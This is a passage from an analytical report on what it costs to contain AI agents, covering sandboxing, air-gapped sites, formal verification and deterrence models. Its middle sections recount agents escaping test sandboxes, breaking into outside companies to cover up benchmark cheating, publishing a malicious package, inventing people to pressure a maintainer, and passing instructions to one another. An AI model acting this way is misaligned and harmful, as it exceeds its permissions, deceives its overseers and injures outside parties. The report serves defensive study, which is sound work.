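Anthropic also found that the parts it built itself were weaker than the standard ones. The hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filters all held up, while its own network proxy failed. Defenders who already use a good microVM may therefore gain more by testing their package server and proxies than by buying another layer of isolation.

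### Cutting the network and moving to a separate site

Taking away internet access removes a large part of the attack surface and costs almost nothing in equipment, but the sandbox usually keeps one connection because the model runs on other machines. At DeepSeek, a single gateway carries every command to a sandbox and every result from it. The network blocks any other route between the sandboxes and the servers that train the model, so the gateway is the obvious place to attack.

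Without the internet, an agent can't look up documentation, install a package nobody anticipated, test a program against a live service or send its finished work to a customer. The defender can supply some of this in advance. In one week, DeepSeek's container sandboxes used 102,171 prepared workspaces, each containing a task's code and the software it needs. Together with the microVMs' files, the workspaces in use totaled more than 130 TB. Preparing material in advance is practical for training, where the company already knows the tasks, but much less practical for an agent that must handle whatever task a customer gives it.

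A cheaper compromise is to allow downloads from only some sources. DeepSeek's users, for example, can let a sandbox download Python packages but block JavaScript ones. Each permitted source preserves more of the agent's usefulness but also gives the agent another service to attack or misuse.

A physically separate site goes further by keeping the sandboxes, the model and the storage in a building with no outside network. People carry data in and out or send it through a tightly restricted link. The agent can work at full speed on whatever is already inside. It can attack as much code as before, but a flaw in that code no longer leads directly to the internet. The defender has to trust the staff, the equipment suppliers and anything that crosses the boundary.

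The best-known standard for this kind of protection is RAND's set of five security levels for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Level 5 is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. RAND expected reaching it to take years and require help from governments. The levels describe protective measures but not their prices, so a defender can't take a budget from them.

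RAND designed them mainly to stop outsiders from stealing weights, which is easier than containing an agent in one respect, because weights are very large files. If the site's outgoing link carries at most one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte takes more than eleven days, and someone may notice. An agent could do harm with a password or a few lines of malicious code, which would pass through the same link in a fraction of a second. A defender containing an agent must therefore inspect the outgoing data as well as limit its volume.

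### What the seL4 proof guarantees

All these methods rely on the assumption that the software enforcing the boundary works. Formal verification can replace part of that assumption with a computer-checked mathematical proof. The proof covers every case that its description of the system allows, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried.

The classic example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel that does only the most basic jobs and leaves the rest to programs outside it. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do. They then proved that a more detailed, executable version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the executable version allows. Anything they prove about the abstract specification, such as that one program can't change another's memory without permission, therefore also holds for the code.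 If the proof's assumptions are true, the code has no programming errors that break the specification, so an agent can't find one however long it searches.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying 8,700 lines of C took about 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 4.6 hours per line of code. If a person-year costs $200,000, the proof cost about $4 million, or $460 per line of code.

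The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. A processor that leaks information through the timing of its operations can therefore undermine a system whose code is perfect. The proof also doesn't cover whether the owner has set the permissions sensibly. If the owner gives an agent access to a package server, a verified kernel will carry the agent's requests there. The drivers, the network software and the Linux system that an agent would normally need all run outside the microkernel, and each can have flaws.

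### How much cheaper AI has made proofs

MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they verified all of xv6, a teaching operating system, in 102 days, including the time to build their verification framework. They laid out the overall plan themselves and relied heavily on Claude Code to write the proofs.

| | seL4 | xv6 with AI agents |
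|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years | About 0.56 person-years |
| Hours per line of code | 4.6 | 0.17 |
| Cost per line at $200,000 a person-year | $460 | $17 |

The cost of human labor per line fell by a factor of about 27 from seL4 to xv6, assuming both xv6 researchers worked full time throughout and leaving out the price of running the AI agents. The comparison isn't entirely fair to seL4, whose team worked with much older tools and proved different properties. The MIT researchers are also experts in this field, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. But nobody had to read the 1.6 million lines, because a small, trusted program checked them.

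The xv6 proof covers some things that the original seL4 proof assumed. It applies to the compiled program instead of the source code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, and it includes the assembly code and a detailed model of the processor. It also contains a small result about containment. If a user runs an unverified program in xv6's sandbox, the theorem guarantees that the program can't corrupt the kernel or change any file that it wasn't already given access to.

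It doesn't prove that one program can't leak information to another, which is Lampson's confinement problem. It also doesn't prove that the system will keep making progress, so a program might still be able to freeze it. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor. The bug in the model shows that the description behind a proof can be wrong too.

Other work supports this. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that a company can run on its own computers, and it proved 51.67% of 660 important theorems from seL4. The previous best result on seL4 was 27.06%, which GPT-4 achieved on a different selection of theorems. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes one researcher directing AI agents for five weeks on work that ran from application code through a verified compiler to a processor design sent for manufacture. Hickey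 argues that proofs have gone from an expense to a saving, because one person can safely direct a great deal of machine work if a proof checker rejects every mistake. But a checker rejects only the mistakes that the specification rules out, so people still have to get the specification right.

The most useful progress for sandboxes may be a product that defenders can rent. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines on its cloud servers, became generally available in June 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Amazon has proved that a virtual machine's private data stays secret and unaltered during the operations that start, run and shut down the machine. Amazon has not yet proved this for other operations, and the proof assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Amazon pays for the proof once and spreads the cost over all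 its customers.

Verifying everything an agent can reach would be far more expensive. Anjali and colleagues counted 806,318 lines in the Linux kernel they tested. Proving that kernel correct would cost about $370 million at seL4's cost per line, or about $14 million at xv6's. Both estimates are probably too low, because the parts of a large kernel interact in more ways and its developers change it constantly. Even at $14 million, it makes more sense to verify a small core and keep the agent away from the rest.

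### Which costs grow with the agent's skill

When a defender and an agent race to find a flaw, the defence needed to deter the agent grows in proportion to the agent's skill. A valid proof removes the code it covers from that race, however skilled the agent is. In the earlier example, five independent flaws, each with a 50% chance of leading to a compromise, gave the agent a 97% chance overall. If a proof had ruled out four of them, the chance would have been 50%. The defender would still have to find and repair the fifth, at a cost that rises with each new model.

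The servers, memory and extra time per action that isolation requires don't depend on the agent's skill either, although a company pays for them in every sandbox. A proof needs some upkeep, because changes to the code can require new proofs. Testing, repairing and monitoring the unverified parts costs more as the agent gets better at hacking, unless AI also makes that work cheaper.

The more valuable an agent is, the more a company loses by restricting it, as the earlier example of removing network access showed. An agent's value also tends to grow with its skill. This lost work may be the largest cost of containment, but a company can easily overlook it because it doesn't appear on any bill.

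### When removing the network costs more than the hardware

The agent from the first section is worth $10 million a year and could cause a $300 million loss if it escaped. The company can filter the agent's internet connection, cut it, or move everything to a separate site. The percentages and prices below are invented, and the table leaves out testing and repair on the assumption that they cost the same in each case.

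| Arrangement | Hardware per year | Lost output | Yearly chance of escape | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVMs with a filtered connection | $0.1 million | 2%, or $0.2 million | 1% | $3 million | $3.3 million |
| MicroVMs with no internet | $0.2 million | 20%, or $2 million | 0.2% | $0.6 million | $2.8 million |
| Separate site | $1.5 million | 35%, or $3.5 million | 0.05% | $0.15 million | $5.15 million |

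Removing the agent's internet access costs $2 million in lost output, which is ten times the cost of the hardware for that arrangement and more than the cost of the hardware for a separate site. It is still the cheapest of the three options because it lowers the expected loss by $2.4 million. The separate site is the safest but most expensive option, and most of its cost comes from work the agent can no longer do.

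In general, cutting the connection is worthwhile when

Δp × L > u × V + k,

where Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of escape, L is here the total loss from one escape, u is the extra share of output lost, V is the yearly value of the agent, and k is the extra hardware. In this example, Δp is 0.8 percentage points, u is 18% and k is $0.1 million. The two sides are equal when the agent is worth about $12.8 million a year. Above that value, the company would do better to keep the filtered connection and accept the higher risk.

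That result assumes that a more valuable agent is no better at escaping. If its value doubles to $20 million and nothing else changes, the filtered connection costs $3.5 million in total and cutting the internet costs $4.8 million. But if the agent's greater skill also raises its chance of escaping through the filtered connection from 1% to 2%, that option costs $6.5 million, and cutting the internet is again cheaper. The separate site would cost $8.65 million, including $7 million in lost output.

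## How containment failed in 2026 and what the failures cost

Cutting an agent's internet connection reduces the risk, but in most of the escapes disclosed in 2026, the testers wrongly believed the agent was offline. The main exception was OpenAI's case, in which agents broke out through a service they were allowed to use. All the escapes happened while organisations were measuring how well their models could hack, usually with the normal safeguards switched off.

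### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can write a working exploit. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Many of them looked for the answers online instead of solving the tasks. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in the internal package service, reached the internet on 8 July, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

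According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Starting from one server, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. On 19 July they took over a research cluster at OpenAI, partly by exploiting a recently published Linux flaw that was still unpatched there.

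According to Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, describing it as unlike anything it had handled before. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet, because of their activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI staff connected the agents to the intrusion on 20 July.

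### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through the package service and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after agents overloaded the package service and knocked it out, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it.

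This time OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the route it knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, the agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. In the race model's terms, fixing the known flaw gained the defender about a day.

Stopping the run in June and patching the service would therefore probably not have been enough. OpenAI needed to conclude that the service was too dangerous to leave within the agents' reach. It did so after the break-in, when it removed the service from that environment. The people who could have made this decision in early July didn't understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Passing that observation on would have taken almost no effort.

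Better monitoring might also have worked. OpenAI already used AI to monitor agents' written reasoning in much of its training and internal programming, but not in these tests. It estimates that its August version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Because the events of June showed that alerts help only if someone acts on them, staff must now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

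### One testing company behind seven cases

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, had mistakenly left some of its test environments connected to the internet. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. While looking for something to attack, some of the agents found real companies.

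Anthropic went looking for such cases after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents, the earliest from April:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.
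- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the agent then used.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the company was real.

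Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the causes. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because the agents had been told they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

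The other cases are less well documented. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models exploited a real website at Irregular, again because the site shared a name with a fictional target. Meta said that its model exploited a flaw in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The model also changed that company's internal systems, according to a source quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May. A Google executive said that it stopped each time it realised the company was real (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026), and it reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

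These failures were related. An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). If anyone had discovered the open connection in January and told the other customers, most of the later break-ins might not have happened. Bono's argument that companies share too little security information seems to apply here.

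### The UK institute's open connection

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents were given internet access so that they could download tools. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

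In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The activity began on 25 July and lasted until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the system. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. Both delays count towards the recovery rate μ in the race model, but halving the time to notice would have saved about a day and a half, compared with half an hour for halving the time to respond.

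The institute doesn't call this a sandbox escape, because it had opened the connection itself and no agent tried to break into its other systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* also warns against confusing an escape with the use of a connection that the evaluator opened. Although the distinction made no difference to the maintainer, it matters when deciding what to repair.

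### Would a harder sandbox have helped?

| Case | What failed | Time before the operator noticed | Would a harder sandbox have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in a permitted service, after missed warnings | 11 days | Only if the hardening covered the package service |
| Anthropic, four cases | Connection left open by mistake | Up to about seven months | No |
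| OpenAI at Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Not stated | No |
| Meta | Connection left open by mistake | Not stated | No |
| Google | Connection left open by mistake | About two months | No |
| UK AISI | Connection left open on purpose | About three days | No |

If Google's three break-ins count as one case, seven of the nine cases came from a connection that someone had failed to close. A program that tries to reach an outside address before each test takes seconds to run and would have helped in all seven, whereas a microVM, a second kernel or a mathematical proof would not have.

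Such a check can be worth millions of dollars a year. In the last section's example, cutting the internet connection lowered the yearly chance of a $300 million escape to 0.2%. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone leaves the connection open by mistake, and that the agent escapes half the time when that happens. The overall chance of escape rises to about 1.2%, and the expected yearly loss rises from $0.6 million to $3.6 million. Cutting the connection would then be riskier than filtering it, as long as the filter had no such mistakes. The defender could pay up to $3 million a year for checks that removed the error and still break even.

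Even for OpenAI, a stronger virtual machine alone would probably not have been enough. Two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, but the network controls still blocked one of them when it tried to reach the internet. That agent got out only by exploiting the package service. OpenAI has since moved this work into microVMs and put the network controls in two independent layers.

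Hard sandboxes still matter. Careless mistakes may account for most of the recorded failures in 2026 because few agents could yet defeat a properly closed boundary. Checking a connection costs about the same however skilled the agent is, so companies can prevent these mistakes cheaply. The remaining failures will be more like OpenAI's, which cost more to prevent as agents become more skilled.

### What the incidents cost

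None of the organisations has given a total cost for its incident. Delay was probably the most damaging result. On 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI discovered the escape, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company shut down the research model behind most of the activity and every model derived from it. It also rebuilt the compromised cluster, a database and the storage systems.

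Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and briefly stopped its own hacking tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. At $200,000 per person per year, three months of their time would cost $7.5 million. That figure is a rough guide to what an alarmed company may spend on security. It is not a cost of the July disclosures, because the effort began in April, before anyone knew of the incidents.

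Investigating is cheaper. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. If each took 10,000 tokens to read, the bill would be about $740,000 at Mythos 5.2's list price of $8 per million tokens, and Anthropic presumably pays less than that.

The victims had to pay for investigations too. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). If each action took an engineer five minutes, the work would take almost 1,500 hours and cost about $220,000 at $150 an hour. Hugging Face also had to replace stolen credentials and repair its systems, and the outside experts OpenAI hired worked for OpenAI, not Hugging Face. The contest models leave out such losses to bystanders.

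Regulators may shift some of that cost back to the companies. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October, according to *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was studying the answers and could open formal investigations that month. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, which is $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion, the same as the loss in the running example. A fine that large would change the calculation considerably, but only if companies expect it before they decide how much to spend on containment.

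In the United States, members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's sandboxing, its monitoring, and how it authorises tests with weaker safeguards. Answering such letters takes staff time, but the letters have so far carried no penalty.

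Insurers could eventually supply the missing prices, since they have to estimate how often such events happen and what they cost. There is little sign of this yet. Neither OpenAI's August summary nor Anthropic's July account mentions an insurance claim, a higher premium or a refusal of cover.

### Should hacking tests run online?

The argument for giving agents internet access is that it makes tests more realistic. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so an agent tested without the internet may seem less dangerous than it is, and its defender may then spend too little on protection. The UK institute had accepted the risk for earlier models for this reason, and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

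Since the incidents, the main testers have moved towards keeping tests offline by default. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. It will consider exceptions if the tester can reliably detect and halt an agent that exceeds its permitted limits. The UK institute now requires a justification for internet access and is building finer network controls. OpenAI bars its high-risk research workloads from the internet, apart from a restricted service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Irregular is writing a paper on good practice for the whole industry.

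They still have to decide how much realism to give up. Stored pages or a simulated internet could preserve some of it, but more realistic simulations in training and testing also give an agent more reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. Anthropic's agents had been told they were in a simulation, and one decided that it had reached a full replica of the internet. Anthropic therefore now recommends instructing agents not to use the internet, rather than telling them they have no access, because that claim may turn out to be false.

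Testers can also remove impossible tasks, which contributed to failures at several organisations. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but they made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. At the UK institute, faulty instructions sometimes led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going out of bounds, though some agents there misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Checking that a task has a solution takes fairly little effort, but testers learn the most about a new model from the very hardest tasks.

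### How often containment fails

The disclosures don't show how often containment works. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs broke into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. At the UK institute, 10 of 122 runs went out of bounds, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high. The UK figure counts attempts as well as successes, and it comes from a few very capable models given a hard task and an open connection. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent would defeat a closed sandbox.

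The closest thing to evidence that containment worked also comes from Anthropic. It reviewed recent tests run in its own sandboxes and found that models had exploited several configuration mistakes, but found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems that were off limits. Anthropic didn't publish the number of runs, so a rate can't be calculated.

The record also overrepresents organisations that looked for incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and most of the known victims of its models hadn't noticed the intrusion, so some incidents elsewhere have probably gone undetected. But the same agents would probably cause less trouble in ordinary use, where nobody is asking them to hack. Most of them also lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the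 three incidents it studied closely.

### Agents that gained nothing

OpenAI's agents behaved very differently from the calculating attacker in the contest models. Breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores. Most already had the answer they needed, in many cases for days, but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the break-in as an effort to cover up the cheating.

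In the race model, any defence, however weak, deters an agent that has nothing to gain from escaping. In practice, an agent acts on what it believes it will gain, and these agents were wrong about that. Even if a defender works out that escaping would gain an agent nothing, the defender can't rely on the agent to realise this.

The models also assume that each agent does its own searching. OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials and working methods on an improvised message board, so only one agent had to make each discovery. If 100 agents can use a flaw that one of them found, the average search effort per agent falls to a hundredth, and deterring them takes a hundred times as much defence. Later agents at the UK institute also reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

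Agents' beliefs about what they were allowed to do seem to have mattered more than costs. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, judged the hacking unethical and refused to join.

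This kind of restraint isn't dependable yet. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, and in July that looked like progress. But when Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same incident, the model kept attacking most of the time.

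## When to stop relying on containment and what can take its place

Simple mistakes caused most of the 2026 failures, so better-run sandboxes would have prevented them. Security experts disagree about whether better sandboxes will be enough once agents can defeat a well-built one. The answer depends on how much containment would cost the defender, and on whether changing the agent or its job would give the same protection for less.

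### The dispute over better sandboxes

Trail of Bits concluded from its August exercise that people can no longer assume an ordinary virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. Schneier (2026) also wrote, in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, that this approach "won't work."

Other engineers reply that there is nothing magical about these models, and that if AI companies keep testing the best virtual machines and fixing the flaws they find, the models will eventually have nothing left to exploit. The details of the exercise partly support this. The agent's first success crashed the computer instead of ending in a clean escape, and its first two successes relied on flaws that were already public. Only the last, against software built from the newest source code, required several unknown flaws. According to a comment on Schneier's post, a developer of QEMU, the program that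 ran the virtual machine, said that one flaw was in a feature that only very old versions of Windows need, and that the feature should be retired. When the agent attacked Firecracker, it crashed the host machine through Linux kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the newest version. It didn't get out, although the engineer thought it might have with more time.

Some investors also expect the danger to pass. Activant Capital's *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026) predicts more incidents like the one at Hugging Face before it does.

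In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) assesses the dispute and points out that agents were still escaping in September. OpenAI had just paused further training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a chatbot outside its environment. This happened two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had good reason to be careful.

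Another problem is that isolated agents can still influence one another. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but left one another instructions in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did (Green, quoted in Willison, 2026). Green argues that personal assistants could pass instructions the same way through email or shared documents, which would provide what a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, needs. Even perfect virtual machines wouldn't prevent this, because the instructions travel through a channel the agents are allowed to use.

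An agent can also do harm without leaving its sandbox. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, describes a consumer assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation while trying to book a class for its user. The group calls this a failure of authority rather than containment. The assistant was allowed to contact the booking service, but nobody had limited whose reservations it could change.

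In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security practitioners that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem, and they expect it to stay manageable only if companies invest enough. They also admit that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

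Both sides of the dispute are probably right about different agents. A defender can close nearly every route out for an agent that works on known tasks with files prepared in advance. An agent that reads email, installs software and contacts customers needs many open routes, and repairing the virtual machine leaves most of them open. Even people who look for protections other than sandboxes want to keep some boundary. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calling for contained systems "whose behavior we can observe, limits we can test".

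### What deterrence costs at today's prices

In the race model, deterrence is worth buying only while κ ≤ Lc/(2vr). Researchers have measured part of this, because c/r is what an agent spends on average to find a way out. The rule is easier to use in dollars. Full deterrence costs

κ × (the agent's gain from an escape) ÷ (c/r),

and it is worth buying only if this is no more than half the loss from an escape.

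It is important to adjust κ because the defender has to remove the particular flaw the agent would use, and most repairs remove some other flaw. The simulated overlap rates from earlier suggest that a defender must fix about 11 flaws in young software, or 125 in mature software, to remove one that an attacker holds.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's cost of an escape (c/r) | $250,000 | Google's reward for a KVM escape, a price for human work |
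| | $5,000 | Rounded from measured AI costs of about $500 to $8,300 |
| | $500 | Assumed: a further tenfold fall, which might take a year |
| Defender's cost of removing the agent's flaw (κ) | $468 | Repair example with assumed hours and wages, mostly automated |
| | $2,600 | Same example, mostly human work |
| | $28,600 | 11 repairs at $2,600 |
| | $325,000 | 125 repairs at $2,600 |
| Loss from an escape | $300 million | Assumed |
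| Agent's gain from an escape | $3 million | Assumed |
| Usable flaws | One a year | Assumed |
| Defence already in place | None | Assumed |
| Most the company can afford | $4 million a year | Assumed: the agent is worth $10 million and a weaker one would leave $6 million |

If c stays fixed, the fall from $250,000 to $5,000 means r has risen 50-fold, and the fall to $500 means it has risen another tenfold. The next table shows the yearly cost of full deterrence.

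| κ | Escape costs the agent $250,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $468 | $5,600 | $280,000 | $2.8 million |
| $2,600 | $31,000 | $1.6 million | $15.6 million |
| $28,600 | $340,000 | $17 million | $172 million |
| $325,000 | $3.9 million | $195 million | $1.95 billion |

At the human price of an escape, the company can afford deterrence in every row of the table, though only barely in the last. If the price falls to $5,000, it can afford deterrence only if each repair is likely to fix the flaw the agent would use. At $500, it also needs AI to do most of the repair work.

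When deterrence costs between $4 million and $150 million, it is still cheaper than running the agent unprotected, but the company would do better to use the weaker agent. A company that looks only at the break-even rule would keep paying for deterrence. Above $150 million, deterrence isn't worth buying even for an agent the company can't do without.

Buying slightly less defence doesn't make the agent worth running. Allowing a 1% chance of compromise, an expected loss of $3 million, still takes 98% of the spending needed for full deterrence.

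The agent's $3 million gain is the least certain number here, because nobody has measured what an escape is worth to an agent. The cost of deterrence is proportional to that gain, so an agent that valued escape at $30,000 would cost a hundredth as much to deter. The agent also doesn't pay for its own computing. If it treats each dollar of the defender's computing as a cost of one cent, every figure in the table is a hundred times too low.

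The $15.6 million case is useful because it doesn't depend on bad luck. AI makes escapes ten times cheaper while repairs still depend on people, so an agent that was affordable at $1.6 million a year no longer is. The defender can then stop relying on containment to deter the agent, keep the sandbox to catch accidents, and look for another term that is cheaper to change.

### Giving the agent less to damage

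Lowering L means giving the agent less data and authority, so an escape or a mistake does less harm. In the gym case, a permission limited to the user's own bookings would have been enough. CoSAI recommends passwords that expire when a task ends, and says that an agent that delegates work should never pass on more authority than it has. The defender can check such limits by reading a list of permissions, without knowing the agent's skill or motives.

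A smaller loss from an escape makes deterrence less worthwhile. The table shows the defender's best choice in the $15.6 million case as that loss falls.

| Loss from an escape | Best spending on defence | Chance of compromise | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $15.6 million | 0% | 0 | $15.6 million |
| $30 million | $14.4 million | 4% | $1.2 million | $15.6 million |
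| $10 million | $1.6 million | 68% | $6.8 million | $8.4 million |
| $3 million | $0.14 million | 90% | $2.7 million | $2.9 million |

If the loss were $3 million, the company would accept a 90% chance of compromise and could afford the agent again. Reducing L can never raise the total, because the defender could keep its old level of defence and lose less. But L may have to fall a lot before the total changes much. Here, cutting the loss from $300 million to $30 million saves almost nothing.

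This works only if L includes harm to everyone. A company that protects its own data but leaves the agent able to attack strangers has lowered its own loss, so it has less reason to prevent those attacks.

The main objection is that agents are useful because of their authority. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and the company says its developers are more productive as a result. Its safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Companies are therefore raising L even as they look for ways to contain agents, and a defender who wants to lower L has to give up some of that productivity.

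### Shorter runs and fresh starts

Trail of Bits advises limiting how long an agent can operate and giving it a clean environment for each use. A limit on time or computing prevents any search that would exceed it, which is an extreme way of raising c. Starting with a clean environment also erases the agent's earlier progress.

Suppose an escape takes three discoveries in a row, each needing four hours on average, for an average total of 12 hours. If every run ends after two hours and the next starts from nothing, only about 1.4% of runs complete all three. The average search time needed for one escape rises from 12 hours to about 138. If the agent's cost rises by the same factor, the cost of deterrence falls from $15.6 million to about $1.4 million.

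The restriction is cheap to set up but rules out long tasks. If a fifth of the agent's value comes from tasks longer than two hours, the company loses $2 million a year. Adding the $1.4 million brings the total to $3.4 million, which is still within the $4 million the company can afford.

The benefit of clean starts depends on how escapes happen. If one lucky discovery is enough to escape, a clean start doesn't help, because the agent had no progress to lose. Clean starts also fail if agents can leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's did, so the defender has to clear every place that more than one run can write to. A longer search doesn't deter an agent that ignores how much effort escaping takes. It would still get out in about one of every 70 runs.

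### Faster shutdown and recovery

A higher μ shortens a compromise, which reduces both the defender's loss and the agent's gain. If the defender ends a compromise in three days instead of twelve, deterrence in the $15.6 million case costs $3.9 million, plus whatever the faster response costs.

Majumdar and Chavan tested this in simulations. Without extra spending, attackers succeeded half the time, and the average time under compromise was 0.50 units per opportunity, counting the attacks that failed. Investing in finding flaws cut the success rate to 33% and the average time to 0.33. Investing in recovery cut the success rate slightly less, to 36%, but cut the average time further, to 0.22. They also found that if recovery is cheap enough, deterring the attacker through faster recovery alone is worthwhile, however much it costs to find flaws.

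A defender can prepare for a quick shutdown by keeping the off switch where the agent can't reach it. James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali designed Guillotine, a hypervisor for powerful AI models (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). It keeps the model off outside networks, enforces the isolation in hardware and adds fail-safes modelled on the containment structures of nuclear power plants. CoSAI recommends a simpler measure, a circuit breaker that suspends an agent when its access looks abnormal. Both need monitoring that detects the problem and staff who are allowed to stop valuable work.

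The cost of false alarms is modest. An agent service worth $10 million a year earns about $1,140 an hour, so stopping all of it for half an hour every day would cost about $208,000 a year. That is far less than the saving from shortening a compromise from twelve days to three.

As before, speed helps much less against irreversible harm, such as a leaked secret.

### Agents without hacking skill

Most office work doesn't require an agent that can break into a hypervisor. An agent with a tenth of the hacking skill would cost a tenth as much to deter, or $1.6 million in the running example.

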